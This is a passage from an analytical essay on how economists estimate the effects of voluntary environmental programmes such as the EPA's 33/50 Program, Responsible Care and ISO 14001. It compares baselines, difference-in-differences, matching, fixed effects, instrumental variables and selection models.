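A company can miss a target it took seriously. Suppose it promises to cut its emissions by 30 per cent and manages 20 per cent, but would have cut them by only 5 per cent without the pledge. The company missed its target, but the pledge quadrupled its reduction. German cement makers, by contrast, chose a target that their earlier trend would have met without any pledge. Ranking the two pledges by whether the companies kept them would put the cement makers first.

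Showing that a pledge was insincere requires evidence beyond the result, such as whether the company budgeted for the work, whether it changed its plans after signing, and how it reported its progress. A utility that publishes only its successful projects misleads people whether or not it meets its target, while one that misses its target because a nuclear plant closed unexpectedly has not misled anyone if it says so.

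Some defenders of ambitious pledges argue that even empty talk can lead to action. A company that announces a target may have to hire someone to measure its emissions, and that person may find cheap ways to cut them. Employees, investors and campaigners can also quote the target back at the managers who set it. If so, a researcher who measures results after two or three years could mistake a slow start for symbolic adoption. Climate Challenge is a poor test of this argument, since it lasted only six years and some late joiners signed in 1998.

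The argument that talk leads to later action is plausible, but it can be tested only if its defenders say in advance how long the change should take. Within that period, adopters should begin to improve faster than similar non-adopters. Matisoff's results for carbon intensity fit this prediction, but they fit equally well if managers had decided to act before joining.

Lyon and Maxwell's model suggests another reason for caution about punishing companies whose results fall short. In the model, activists penalise companies only for hiding a failure. If they punished admitted failures just as heavily, companies would have less reason to admit them, and might also set easier targets or none at all. Campaigners who want companies to be open therefore have reason to be more lenient when a company reports a shortfall itself than when they have to uncover it.

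## Baselines, matching and trends: the 33/50 Program

Economists could study the 33/50 Program closely because both members and non-members had to report their toxic releases to the Toxics Release Inventory. Although most of them used this register, some found that the programme had no effect and others that it cut members' releases by a quarter or more. They disagree mainly because they compared members with different things.

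### What the EPA claimed

The 17 chemicals included metals such as lead and mercury and solvents such as toluene. The EPA chose them because they were highly toxic, industry released them in large quantities and there seemed to be practical ways to reduce them. In early 1991 it invited about 600 companies with large releases (555 by the count in *Resources*), and in later rounds more than 7,000 others. Members could use any reduction method and measure progress from 1988 or any later year. The EPA assured companies that it would not penalise them for refusing to join or for missing the goals, according to *Is there Life after Death?* (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash 2016).

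EPA's *The 33/50 Program* presents the result as a clear success. Companies reported nearly 1.5 billion pounds of releases and transfers of the 17 chemicals in 1988 (transfers are shipments to other sites, for example for disposal). By 1995 the total had fallen by 824 million pounds, or 55 per cent, exceeding the goal of 750 million.

Other figures for the same fall are lower. Hoang and colleagues cite EPA figures of 51 per cent for members and 38 per cent for non-members. Members accounted for about 61 per cent of releases in 1988, so these figures imply an overall fall of 46 per cent. *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008) repeats the 55 per cent figure but also reports falls of 86 per cent for two of the chemicals, which made up 14 per cent of the 1988 total, and 40 per cent for the other 15. Those falls also imply 46 per cent overall. Neither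 paper explains the gap between 46 and 55 per cent, which is about 130 million pounds of chemicals. The lower figures may leave out transfers or cover slightly different years.

Whichever total is right, it measures an outcome and leaves open how much of the fall the programme caused.

### Moving the baseline

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, examined the figures up to 1992, when reported emissions of the 17 chemicals had fallen by 596 million pounds, or 40 per cent. GAO (1994) found that about 40 per cent of this fall came before the programme's launch in February 1991, and that non-members accounted for 26 per cent of the total fall. These shares overlap because non-members also made some of the early cuts. The EPA's reply to GAO gave separate figures for members and non-members after 1990, so each group's earlier reductions can be calculated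 by subtraction.

| | Cut in 1988–90, before the launch | Cut in 1990–92 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 195 million pounds (21%) | 246 million pounds (34%) |
| Non-members | 43 million pounds (8%) | 112 million pounds (22%) |

From these four numbers one can produce very different estimates of what the programme had achieved by 1992.

| Comparison | Cut credited to the programme |
|---|---|
| Everyone's emissions with their 1988 level | 596 million pounds |
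| Members' emissions with their 1988 level | 441 million pounds |
| Members' emissions with their 1990 level | 246 million pounds |
| Members with non-members, since 1990 | 87 million pounds |
| The same, if members would have kept their earlier lead | About zero |

Counting only members' cuts, the programme falls short of its first goal of 490 million pounds. Moving the baseline to 1990 also excludes the cuts members made before the programme began. If members had cut by 22 per cent from then on, as non-members did, they would have cut about 159 million pounds, which leaves 87 million to attribute to the programme.

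The last row adjusts for the fact that members were already cutting emissions faster than non-members before the programme began. Members cut their emissions by about 13 percentage points more than non-members in the two years before the launch, and by 12 points more in the two years after it. So although members did better than non-members while the programme ran, the gap was not widening any faster than before. The 1988 baseline may have attracted companies that had already cut their emissions, since, as Bi and Khanna point out, it let them claim credit for those cuts.

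However, the members might not have kept up their early pace without the programme. In Resources, the economists Seema Arora and Timothy Cason describe how the first public figures on toxic releases embarrassed large polluters. Monsanto discovered that it was among the largest and pledged to cut its toxic air releases by 90 per cent by the end of 1992. Others approached the EPA after a full-page newspaper advertisement named them. If such companies had made their easiest cuts by 1990, they would otherwise have slowed down, and keeping up the pace would count as an effect of the programme.

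Non-members also began cutting faster after the launch. Arora and Cason think the programme may have helped them by making cleaner substitutes easier to find. If it did, the last two rows of the table understate its effect.

### Difference-in-differences

The estimate of 87 million pounds comes from a simple version of difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters:

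estimate = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

Members' emissions fell by 34% and non-members' by 22%, so the estimate is a reduction of 12 percentage points. Subtracting each group's own starting level removes any stable difference between the groups, so it doesn't matter that the average member emitted about nine times as much as the average non-member in 1988.

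The method needs the two groups to have changed alike in the absence of the programme. In the notation for potential outcomes,

E[Y0 after − Y0 before | D = 1] = E[Y0 after − Y0 before | D = 0]

Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can test it directly, because members' Y0 after the launch cannot be observed. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the launch, and the GAO figures show that they did not. Whether the assumption holds also depends on the unit of measurement, since groups that would have cut by the same percentage would not have cut by the same number of pounds.

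Hoang and colleagues applied the method to about 20,000 plants, weighting releases by toxicity and taking logarithms to compare proportional changes. They estimate that joining reduced a plant's releases of the 17 chemicals by 25 per cent in 1991–95. They accept the assumption of parallel trends because their graphs show members' and non-members' releases moving together from 1988 to 1990.

The graphs don't necessarily contradict the GAO totals, because a few very large emitters dominate a total in pounds, while an average of logarithms gives every plant the same weight. Large members may have been cutting emissions quickly before the launch while typical members were not. But three years of data are a weak check, since groups can follow similar trends for three years and diverge later for reasons unrelated to the program.

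Hoang and colleagues' results for chemicals outside the programme suggest that this happened. They estimate that members' releases of those chemicals were 10 per cent lower in 1991–95 because of the programme, 26 per cent lower in 1996–2004 and 58 per cent lower in 2005–13. They think companies applied what they had learned in the programme to other chemicals. That is possible, but a five-year programme's effect on chemicals it did not cover is unlikely to keep growing for 18 years after it closed. A simpler explanation is that members' releases would have fallen faster than non-members' even without the programme. In that case, some of the 25 per cent is selection bias too.

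### Chemicals that the law was already removing

Arora and Cason compared chemicals instead of companies. Between 1988 and 1990, releases and transfers of the programme's 17 chemicals fell by 16 per cent, while those of other chemicals in the register fell by 24 per cent. Between 1990 and 1991, the declines were 21 per cent for the programme's chemicals and 8 per cent for the others. They concluded that the programme changed what companies did.

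This evidence is better than GAO's comparison over the whole period, because four-year totals don't show the change in 1991, when the programme's chemicals went from falling more slowly than the others to falling much faster. GAO found that the 17 chemicals fell by 40 per cent and the others by 34 per cent, and thought that such similar falls pointed to causes outside the programme. Comparing chemicals, unlike comparing companies, also captures cuts that non-members made because of the programme.

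But the comparison does not account for the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which classed the 17 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants and meant that limits on them would follow. The Act also gave companies extra time to comply if they made large cuts before the EPA proposed those limits. The EPA had chosen the chemicals partly so that cuts under 33/50 could qualify. A company might therefore have made the same cuts to gain the extra time, whether or not it had joined the programme.

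Two of the chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, also damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, required industry to phase them out by 1996. If they made up 14 per cent of the 1988 total and fell by 86 per cent, they account for about 180 million pounds of the 824 million pound reduction that the EPA reported.

A compulsory phase-out can also distort a comparison between members and non-members. Suppose ozone-depleting chemicals make up half of a member's releases and one-tenth of a non-member's. Both companies eliminate those chemicals, as the law requires, and cut their other releases by 20 per cent. The member's total falls by 60 per cent and the non-member's by 28 per cent, although joining made no difference.

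Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, therefore left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals. She found that the programme's effect varied by industry and by whether the releases went into air, water or land. Khanna and Damon (1999) had found that joining significantly reduced releases in the chemical industry. According to Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007), in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, this finding reversed once Gamper-Rabindran excluded the two chemicals.

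Bi and Khanna also separated the two chemicals from the other 15, using a different method, and found that joining reduced releases of those 15 as well. The phase-out did not obviously favour members in their data, since about 30 per cent of participating plants released ozone-depleting chemicals in 1988, the same share as among all eligible plants, though members could still have released more per plant. The phase-out therefore casts serious doubt on the early result for the chemical industry, but it does not settle the question for the programme as a whole.

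### Matching

Matching pairs each member with one or more non-members that resembled it before the programme began. The estimate is the average difference within pairs. It relies on the assumption that among companies with the same measured characteristics, X, those that joined would otherwise have done as well as those that did not:

E[Y0 | D = 1, X] = E[Y0 | D = 0, X]

Matching fails if companies that look alike in the data differ in some other way that affects both joining and releases, such as having cleaner equipment already on order.

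Matching also needs non-members that resemble the members. This was a problem for 33/50, because its members made up about 15 per cent of the companies invited but accounted for 62 per cent of the emissions. A researcher may find no good match for the largest emitters. Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer, but the result then does not measure the program's effect on the companies that contributed most to total emissions.

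Researchers often combine matching with difference-in-differences, comparing changes in releases within each pair instead of levels. The two members of a pair can then release different amounts, as long as their releases would have changed in the same way without the program. This removes the effect of stable differences within a pair, but not the effect of equipment that a participant had already ordered before joining.

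### Which plants had joined

Companies signed up to 33/50, but many of the plants where they released chemicals took no part. In Bi and Khanna's 2008 draft, only 1,033 of the 5,832 plants owned by member companies participated. Most earlier studies either counted each member company as a single participant or assumed that all its plants took part.

Counting all 5,832 plants as participants can hide a real effect. Suppose joining made each of the 1,033 plants cut its releases by an extra 10 per cent and had no effect on the others. If the plants are of similar size, the average effect across all 5,832 will be less than 2 per cent.

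Bi and Khanna compared the participating plants with more than 11,000 others from 1988 to 1995, allowing each plant's releases to depend on those of the year before. They estimate that participating plants cut their releases at an annual rate 35 per cent higher than other plants. If other plants cut by 10 per cent a year, for example, participants would cut by 13.5 per cent. The plants that joined in 1991 made the largest cuts, while later joiners did not do significantly better than non-participants. Bi and Khanna again found faster reductions among participants in the published version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012), but the effect was weaker when they classified plants by whether the company had joined.

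Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, also used records for individual plants but found no effect. They compared participating and non-participating plants among 2,034 belonging to 197 member companies. The title refers to the lack of any specific reward for joining, though Innes and Sam estimate that members faced fewer inspections. (Vidovic's co-author is Neha Khanna, not the Madhu Khanna who worked with Damon and with Bi.)

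Comparing plants within member companies works like matching on the owner. It removes the influence of anything a company's plants share, such as a chief executive who cares about pollution. But it would miss an effect that reached the whole company. If head office responded to the pledge by telling every plant to use less solvent, the plants outside the programme would improve too, and the comparison would show no difference.

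Bi and Khanna's comparison has the opposite weakness. About 42 per cent of their non-participating plants belonged to member companies, and the rest to companies that had not joined. If member companies were already improving faster than others, participating plants would outperform this mixed group even if the programme had no effect.

The participation records may also be incomplete. Bi and Khanna count 1,268 member companies but only 1,033 participating plants, so at least 235 companies had no plant listed. Companies did not have to name their participating plants, and those that named none may have meant the pledge to cover all of them. Some plants in the comparison group may therefore have been participants, which would bias both studies towards finding no effect.

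Comparing the non-participating plants of member companies with plants of companies that never joined would be one way to choose between the two results. If the first group began to improve faster only after 1991, the pledge's effects probably spread within companies, and Vidovic and Khanna's method missed them. If that group had been improving faster since 1988, Bi and Khanna's estimate is probably too high.

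### The estimates side by side

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon | Chemical companies, 1989–93 | Member companies with non-members | Lower releases |
| Gamper-Rabindran | Plants in several industries, 15 chemicals | Plants of member companies with plants of other companies | Varied by industry; the chemical industry result reversed |
| Vidovic and Khanna | 2,034 plants of 197 member companies, 1991–95 | Participating plants with others in member companies | No effect |
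| Bi and Khanna | 12,463 plants, 1988–95 | Participating plants with all others | Faster reductions |
| Hoang and colleagues | About 20,000 plants, 1988–2013 | Participating plants with all others | Releases 25% lower in 1991–95 |

Whether a study examined plants or companies explains less of the disagreement than Bi and Khanna suggest, because two studies of participating plants reached opposite conclusions. The comparison group seems to matter more. The two clearly favourable results for individual plants come from studies whose comparison groups included plants of companies outside the programme, while the study that looked only within member companies found no effect.

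The results also depend on how researchers treat earlier cuts. In a 2007 paper that Bi and Khanna review, Vidovic and Neha Khanna studied companies in a broader set of industries than Khanna and Damon had. They argued that the earlier favourable finding disappears after allowing for cuts made before the programme and for changes that affected all companies in a given year. The GAO totals show the same pattern. But Innes and Sam also allowed for such yearly changes, in a still broader set of industries, and found a large effect, so this adjustment alone cannot explain the differing results either.

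The choice of statistical model can change the estimated effect even within one study. When Hoang and colleagues used a method that relies on which companies the EPA invited first, their estimate for 1991–95 rose from 25 to 66 per cent. When they used a model like Bi and Khanna's, in which each year's releases depend on the previous year's, the estimate became much weaker, though that model failed a test of its assumptions.

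The programme probably led some of the plants that joined early to cut their releases faster, but the evidence does not support a precise figure. The case against using the EPA's total as a measure of the effect is much stronger. Even the comparison of members with non-members that does not adjust for the members' head start puts the programme's effect at only about 15 per cent of the fall by 1992.

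### What lasted after 1995

A company that redesigned a process because of its pledge would probably not undo the work when the programme closed, so a real effect could outlast the programme. Hoang and colleagues estimate that members' releases of the 17 chemicals were still 33 per cent lower in 1996–2004 and 28 per cent lower in 2005–13 than they would otherwise have been. These estimates are reliable only if releases by members and non-members would have followed parallel trends without the programme for more than two decades, which is much less plausible than for five years.

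The same researchers, McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, then used reports from about 12,000 plants to study how plants had reduced their releases (*How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, 2017). The EPA preferred companies to prevent waste at source, for example by changing a solvent. It considered treating the waste afterwards the least desirable alternative to releasing it, but the programme counted all reductions equally.

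McGuire and colleagues estimate that while the programme ran, membership made a plant 9 percentage points more likely to report preventing waste of the targeted chemicals at source. In 1996–2004 members were 5 points less likely to do so, and after that there was no significant difference. The effect on waste treatment lasted longer, with membership raising the likelihood of treating waste by 35 points during the programme, 31 points in 1996–2004 and 24 points in 2005–13.

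If these estimates are right, many members met their pledges with end-of-pipe equipment, which they kept running afterwards. But the register did not record these practices before the programme began, so nobody can check whether members were already treating more waste. The estimate of 35 points is also suspiciously large, given that plants reported treating the targeted chemicals in only 26 per cent of observations. Large plants are more likely to have treatment equipment, and were more likely to belong to member companies. The model adjusts for the parent company's emissions but apparently not for plant size, so some of the difference may be due to selection.

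McGuire and colleagues also report that Bi and Khanna found no effect on releases in the years just after the programme ended. That conflicts with Hoang and colleagues' figure of 33 per cent, although the periods differ.

### Climate Wise and the 1605(b) registry

Morgenstern and colleagues used matching to evaluate two voluntary climate programmes. The EPA started the first, Climate Wise, in 1993. It asked industrial companies to estimate their greenhouse gas emissions, pledge specific actions to reduce them and report on progress. In return, the agency offered publicity and free technical advice. The other programme was the 1605(b) registry, where companies reported their own emission cuts.

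No register recorded every manufacturer's greenhouse gas emissions, so Morgenstern and colleagues used confidential census data on what plants spent on fuel and electricity. They linked 2,311 plants to Climate Wise and 1,791 to the registry. Participating plants were much larger than average. They made up only about 1 per cent of the plants in the census, so there were many non-participants to choose matches from.

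Finding two plants with the same size, industry, region, energy use and growth is hard even in a large census. Morgenstern and colleagues instead matched plants on a single number, the propensity score, which is the estimated probability of joining given those characteristics. If two plants each had a 3 per cent chance of joining in 1996 and only one did, they form a pair, even if one is larger and the other uses more energy. Matching on this score balances the measured characteristics on average, as Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin showed in 1983, but it does not correct for differences in unmeasured ones.

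Within each pair, Morgenstern and colleagues compared how energy spending changed over the following one, two and three years. They conclude that neither programme changed spending on fuel or electricity by more than 10 per cent, and that the effect was probably less than 5 per cent. They found almost no evidence of an effect on fuel spending. Climate Wise members' electricity spending rose by 3 to 5 per cent relative to their matches, but the difference disappeared after two years. Registry participants' electricity spending fell by 4 to 8 per cent relative to their matches, and the difference lasted at least three years.

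The rise in electricity use under Climate Wise may come from imperfect matching. Faster-growing plants were more likely to join, and growing plants use more electricity. Morgenstern and colleagues matched partly on growth in sales but could not separate higher prices from higher output. Plants may also have switched from burning fuel to electricity, which would reduce the emissions they reported while raising those of power stations.

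Morgenstern and colleagues also tried a statistical correction for unmeasured differences between participants and other plants. The resulting estimates of Climate Wise's effect on electricity spending ranged from a fall of 76 per cent for plants that joined in 1999 to a rise of 82 per cent for those that joined in 1994. They reasonably distrusted these results and preferred matching, which gave far more stable estimates. But stable estimates can still be biased, and preferring matching means assuming that the census measured the differences that mattered.

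The small estimates could also understate the programmes' effects. When a company joined, Morgenstern and colleagues counted all its plants as participants, so an effect at only a few of them would be hard to detect, as in the studies of 33/50. Energy spending is also an imperfect measure of emissions. A plant that switches from coal to gas can emit less without spending less, and some chemical plants pledged to cut nitrous oxide, which does not come from their energy use.

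Morgenstern and colleagues were not surprised to find so little. Energy costs money, so plants already had a reason to use less of it. Before 1988, by contrast, few companies had much reason even to count their toxic releases. But Morgenstern and colleagues also cite the economist Stephen DeCanio, who found that projects under the EPA's Green Lights programme earned an average real return of 45 per cent a year, so some companies had left large energy savings unclaimed.

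## Fixed effects and instrumental variables: Responsible Care and ISO 14001

Matching balances only the characteristics that researchers have measured. Fixed effects, instrumental variables and selection models can also correct for some unmeasured differences, such as a company's long-standing attitude to pollution. Each method relies on its own assumptions, and the results of studies of Responsible Care and ISO 14001 depend heavily on them.

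### Measuring chemical plants against their sector

American chemical companies created Responsible Care in 1989, after the accident at Bhopal in India damaged the whole industry's reputation. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. Every member of the industry's trade association had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices.

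King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox took data on releases from the Toxics Release Inventory and weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a fairly harmless one such as isopropyl alcohol.

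A large plant normally releases more than a small one, and a maker of synthetic fibres more than a maker of industrial gases. King and Lenox therefore predicted each plant's releases from its size, measured by its number of employees:

predicted releases = α + β₁ × size + β₂ × size²

They estimated α, β₁ and β₂ separately for each sector in each year. A plant's relative emissions are its actual releases minus its predicted releases, expressed in standard deviations. If plants of a certain size in a certain sector usually release 40 units and one releases 55, that plant is 15 units dirtier than is usual for its size and sector. A firm's score is the average for its plants, weighted by size.

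In 1990, members of Responsible Care were larger than other chemical firms, concentrated more on chemicals and had names that more business students recognised. They also operated in dirtier sectors and were dirtier than other firms in the same sector. That fits adverse selection, but King and Lenox note that members may instead have reported their releases more fully or needed fewer workers for the same output. A plant with few workers looks small in these data, so its releases look high for its size.

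### Why fixed effects gave an uncertain answer

King and Lenox first pooled all firms and years from 1990 onwards and adjusted for measured differences such as size. Members' relative emissions improved more slowly than non-members'. Since members might have differed in unmeasured ways, King and Lenox then used fixed effects.

In its simplest form, a fixed-effects model of firm i in year t is

Yᵢₜ = aᵢ + δDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

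Here aᵢ stands for everything about the firm that stays the same, D is 1 in years when the firm is a member, δ is the effect of membership, and ε is everything else. Subtracting each firm's own average over the years removes aᵢ, whether or not anyone has measured it:

Yᵢₜ − Ȳᵢ = δ(Dᵢₜ − D̄ᵢ) + (εᵢₜ − ε̄ᵢ)

But the subtraction also removes most of the information about membership. Subtracting a firm's average D leaves zero in every year if the firm was always a member (D is always 1) or never joined (D is always 0). Only firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996 provide information about the effect of membership, and the number of members grew by only about 30 in that time.

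The table gives members' yearly improvement relative to non-members', in standard deviations. A negative number means members improved more slowly. The standard error, in brackets, measures the estimate's uncertainty. An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant.

| | Pooled model | Fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | −0.045 (0.014) | −0.070 (0.040) |
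| Plants | −0.021 (0.008) | −0.009 (0.021) |

Neither fixed-effects estimate is statistically significant, so both are compatible with no effect. The estimate for firms became larger and lost significance only because its standard error almost tripled, so the loss of significance doesn't show that selection explained members' slow progress. The estimate for plants fell by more than half, which suggests some selection, though it is also compatible with a modest benefit.

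The firms that changed membership status may not have been typical members. In the 33/50 programme, plants that joined early cut their releases most, so the behaviour of a firm that joined Responsible Care in 1995 may be a poor guide to how the founding firms behaved.

King and Lenox's other test uses information from all the members. The trade association was much older than Responsible Care, so every existing member came under the code in 1990. King and Lenox could therefore compare how members' and non-members' rates of improvement changed after 1989, which is a form of difference-in-differences. For this test they measured improvement as the yearly percentage fall in a firm's total toxicity-weighted releases.

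With fixed effects, non-member firms' rate of improvement rose by about 12 percentage points a year after 1989, while members' rose by about 1 point. For plants, the increases were 19 points for non-members and 11 for members. Both gaps are statistically significant, so this is the study's best evidence that members fell behind. It still assumes that the two groups' rates of improvement would have changed in parallel without Responsible Care, and there were only three years of earlier data to check this. Non-members might also have improved faster because Responsible Care drew attention to them, which would be a spillover.

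Toxicity-weighted releases from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully report large cuts even though they improved no faster than other chemical companies.

### Using a company's other plants as an instrument

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticise King and Lenox's fixed-effects estimates for depending on so few changes in membership. They also distrust some of the data. King and Lenox had employee numbers only for 1996 and estimated those for earlier years, partly from each plant's report of how its output had changed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger say that a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report that change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

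Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables instead. An instrument must affect whether a plant belongs to the programme and must not affect its pollution in any other way. A company joins Responsible Care as a whole, so conditions at one of its plants can influence the membership of all of them. If, for example, local political pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, but the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana.

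If the instrument Z is either present (1) or absent (0), the estimate of the effect is

(average Y when Z = 1 − average Y when Z = 0) ÷ (share of members when Z = 1 − share of members when Z = 0)

Suppose 60 per cent of plants are members when their company's other plants face strict rules, and 40 per cent are when they don't. Average pollution is 97 units in the first group and 100 in the second. If the rules at the other plants affect a plant's pollution only through membership, the 3-unit difference must come from the extra 20 per cent of plants that joined. Joining therefore cut pollution at those plants by an average of 15 units (3 ÷ 0.2).

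The estimate applies only to plants whose membership depends on the instrument. It does not reflect companies that would join whatever happened at their other plants, so it can differ from the effect on adopters, which covers all members.

In their 2013 published version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger analysed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimate that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Average pollution at all plants was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase would offset nearly four years of that decline.

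Their earlier working paper, which covered 2,735 plants and 1,523 firms, had weaker results. Membership had no statistically significant effect on average air pollution per employee, and the likely effect ranged from a 2 per cent cut to a 12 per cent rise. In a few analyses, members' pollution was 7 to 9 per cent higher. The published result is therefore sensitive to the sample or the method, though neither paper found a benefit on average.

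The working paper is less conclusive about small benefits than it seems. The model holds the previous year's pollution constant and estimates that about 90 per cent of any change carries over to the next year. A 2 per cent cut in a plant's pollution each year would therefore build up to about 12 per cent after ten years of membership. Increases would build up in the same way, so a small yearly effect in either direction could matter in the long run.

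According to the working paper, members' average pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6 per cent for non-members. Over ten years, that is a fall of about 72 per cent for members and 23 per cent for non-members. A simple comparison would have suggested that Responsible Care was highly effective.

Over the whole period, members averaged about three times as much pollution per employee as non-members, but a few very toxic plants can dominate such an average. The statistical model uses logarithms, which give more weight to the typical plant. The group of member plants also changed between 1988 and 2001, when the number of member firms rose from 126 to 142 while the number of their plants rose from 804 to 1,199. If members bought plants that were already cleaner than their own, their average would have fallen without any plant reducing its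 pollution.

### What if know-how spreads between plants?

The instrument works only if a company's plants do not share cleaner technology. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger state this assumption, but it is a strong one. If Dow's engineers develop a cleaner process in New Jersey, they can use it in Louisiana whether or not Dow has joined Responsible Care.

In the earlier example, suppose shared know-how accounts for 2 units of the 3-unit difference in pollution. Membership then accounts for only 1 unit, and its true effect is a cut of 5 units per plant, not 15. The direct effect of 2 units produces an error of 10 because the formula divides it by 0.2. If the instrument had changed membership by only 5 percentage points, the error would have been 40 units.

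In that example, shared know-how makes the programme look better than it is, so it could not explain a rise in pollution. But a different instrument can reverse the bias. In one version of the working paper's analysis, plants were less likely to be members if their company's other plants were in counties that breached federal air-quality standards. Those counties are likely to press plants to clean up. If the resulting know-how spread through the company, plants that were less likely to be members would pollute less, and Responsible Care would appear to increase pollution.

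Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested whether their instruments gave compatible estimates. They did, but instruments that share a flaw can give similar wrong estimates. The test also provides little evidence about using the other plants as instruments, because the working paper's strongest instruments were whether the firm had been a member the year before and whether it had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. For companies with several plants, a standard measure of the instruments' combined strength falls from 726 to 21 when the previous year's membership is left out.

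Past membership is a doubtful instrument because companies chose it. A firm that joined the association in the 1980s to lobby against regulation may have found it unusually hard to cut its pollution, and an instrument should be unrelated to such differences between firms. For the published version's full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe the instruments as membership of the association before Responsible Care, which has this weakness, and the share of the plant's industry that had joined.

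Studies with different weaknesses found no average benefit from Responsible Care, which is fairly strong evidence that it failed to speed up cuts in toxic releases. The evidence that it increased pollution is much weaker because it depends on instruments that may not be valid. Neither study measured whether the code prevented accidents, which may have been members' first priority after Bhopal. Both cover only the years before 2002, when Responsible Care began to require outside certification.

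### A selection model of ISO 14001

A facility can get an ISO 14001 certificate without showing that its pollution has fallen or that it obeys the law more often. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash still expected certified facilities to comply better, because the standard requires managers to look for problems and outside auditors to check that they do. They studied 3,709 American facilities, of which 151 had a certificate by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that each facility was out of compliance with air pollution rules.

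Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 per cent of the time and uncertified facilities 12.5 per cent, a difference of about 1 percentage point. After correcting for selection, Potoski and Prakash estimate that certification reduced the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, which they describe as about 25 days a year.

The correction comes from a selection model, a method associated with the economist James Heckman. It has one equation for joining and another for the outcome:

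a facility joins if Zγ + u > 0

Y = Xβ + δD + ε

Z and X are measured characteristics, such as size and past inspections. u stands for the unmeasured reasons for joining, and ε for the unmeasured influences on compliance. An ordinary regression assumes that u and ε are unrelated, while a selection model allows a correlation, ρ, between them.

Suppose that managers who know their plant has ageing equipment are keener to get a certificate. Their plants will break the rules more often than their records suggest, so ρ is positive and a simple comparison understates the effect of certification. If u and ε follow a joint normal distribution, whose shape is the familiar bell curve, the model can calculate the size of the error. For facilities with the same probability p of joining, the average difference in ε between those that join and those that do not is

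ρσ × φ ÷ [p(1 − p)]

where σ is the standard deviation of ε and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the point that cuts off a share p.

Potoski and Prakash estimate ρ at about 0.12. The standard deviation of the outcome is 0.30, and σ should be slightly lower. For a facility with a 4 per cent chance of joining, φ is 0.086 and the formula gives a correction of roughly 8 percentage points. For one with a 20 per cent chance, the correction is about 6 points. The calculation is rough, but it implies that most of the 7.7-point effect comes from the correction for unmeasured differences rather than from anything visible in the facilities' records.

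The result therefore depends on whether the model estimates ρ correctly. It does so partly from an instrument, the facility's toxic emissions in 1995 and 1996. Potoski and Prakash assume that these emissions affect later compliance only by affecting whether the facility joins. They argue that clean air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures, not emission quantities. But a plant with high emissions probably has more equipment that can fail and more procedures to get wrong.

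Potoski and Prakash say their result does not depend on this assumption. Without it, though, the estimate of ρ comes entirely from the bell curve. Only 4 per cent of facilities had a certificate, so the estimate relies on the far end of the curve, where a small departure from the assumed shape can matter a lot.

Taken literally, the estimate means that without certification, the certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 19 per cent of the time, one and a half times as often as the others. That is possible, since facilities with mixed compliance records and those that regulators inspected often were the most likely to join. But the model already adjusts for past compliance and inspections, so the certified facilities would have to differ in some further way that those records did not reveal.

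Potoski and Prakash counted a facility as certified if it had a certificate by December 2001, but measured its compliance from January 2000, so some of the months they credited to the certificate must have come before it. A company may start improving early as it prepares for an audit, but it may also apply for a certificate because its compliance has already improved.

Potoski and Prakash also report better compliance among certified facilities in simpler models, so a small benefit is plausible, but the estimate of 25 days a year is much less certain. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), a separate study of emissions at more than 3,000 facilities, concluded that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others did. It again adjusted for each facility's earlier record and tried to account for its choice to join.

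### Why studies of ISO 14001 disagree

*The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) lists 18 earlier studies, classifying 12 as finding that certification improved environmental performance and 6 as finding that it did not. This count does little to settle whether certification works, because some studies measured toxic releases while others measured recycling, solid waste or dust from cement works, and they covered countries as different as Germany and Vietnam.

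Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in the standard's effect. Arimura, Darnall and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance*, found that the effect varied between countries and types of environmental impact. They suggest that the standard may work better where there are clear opportunities to save money, and for impacts that the law regulates only indirectly. For example, a procedure for tracking waste could help a factory that pays for every load it sends away, but do little about a smokestack that already has to meet a legal limit.

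Results from Japan partly fit that pattern. In *Is a Voluntary Approach an Effective Environmental Policy Instrument?*, Arimura, Hibiki and Katayama found that ISO 14001 helped facilities reduce their natural resource use, solid waste and wastewater. Cutting the first two usually saves money. However, they also found that environmental regulation did not weaken the standard's effect.

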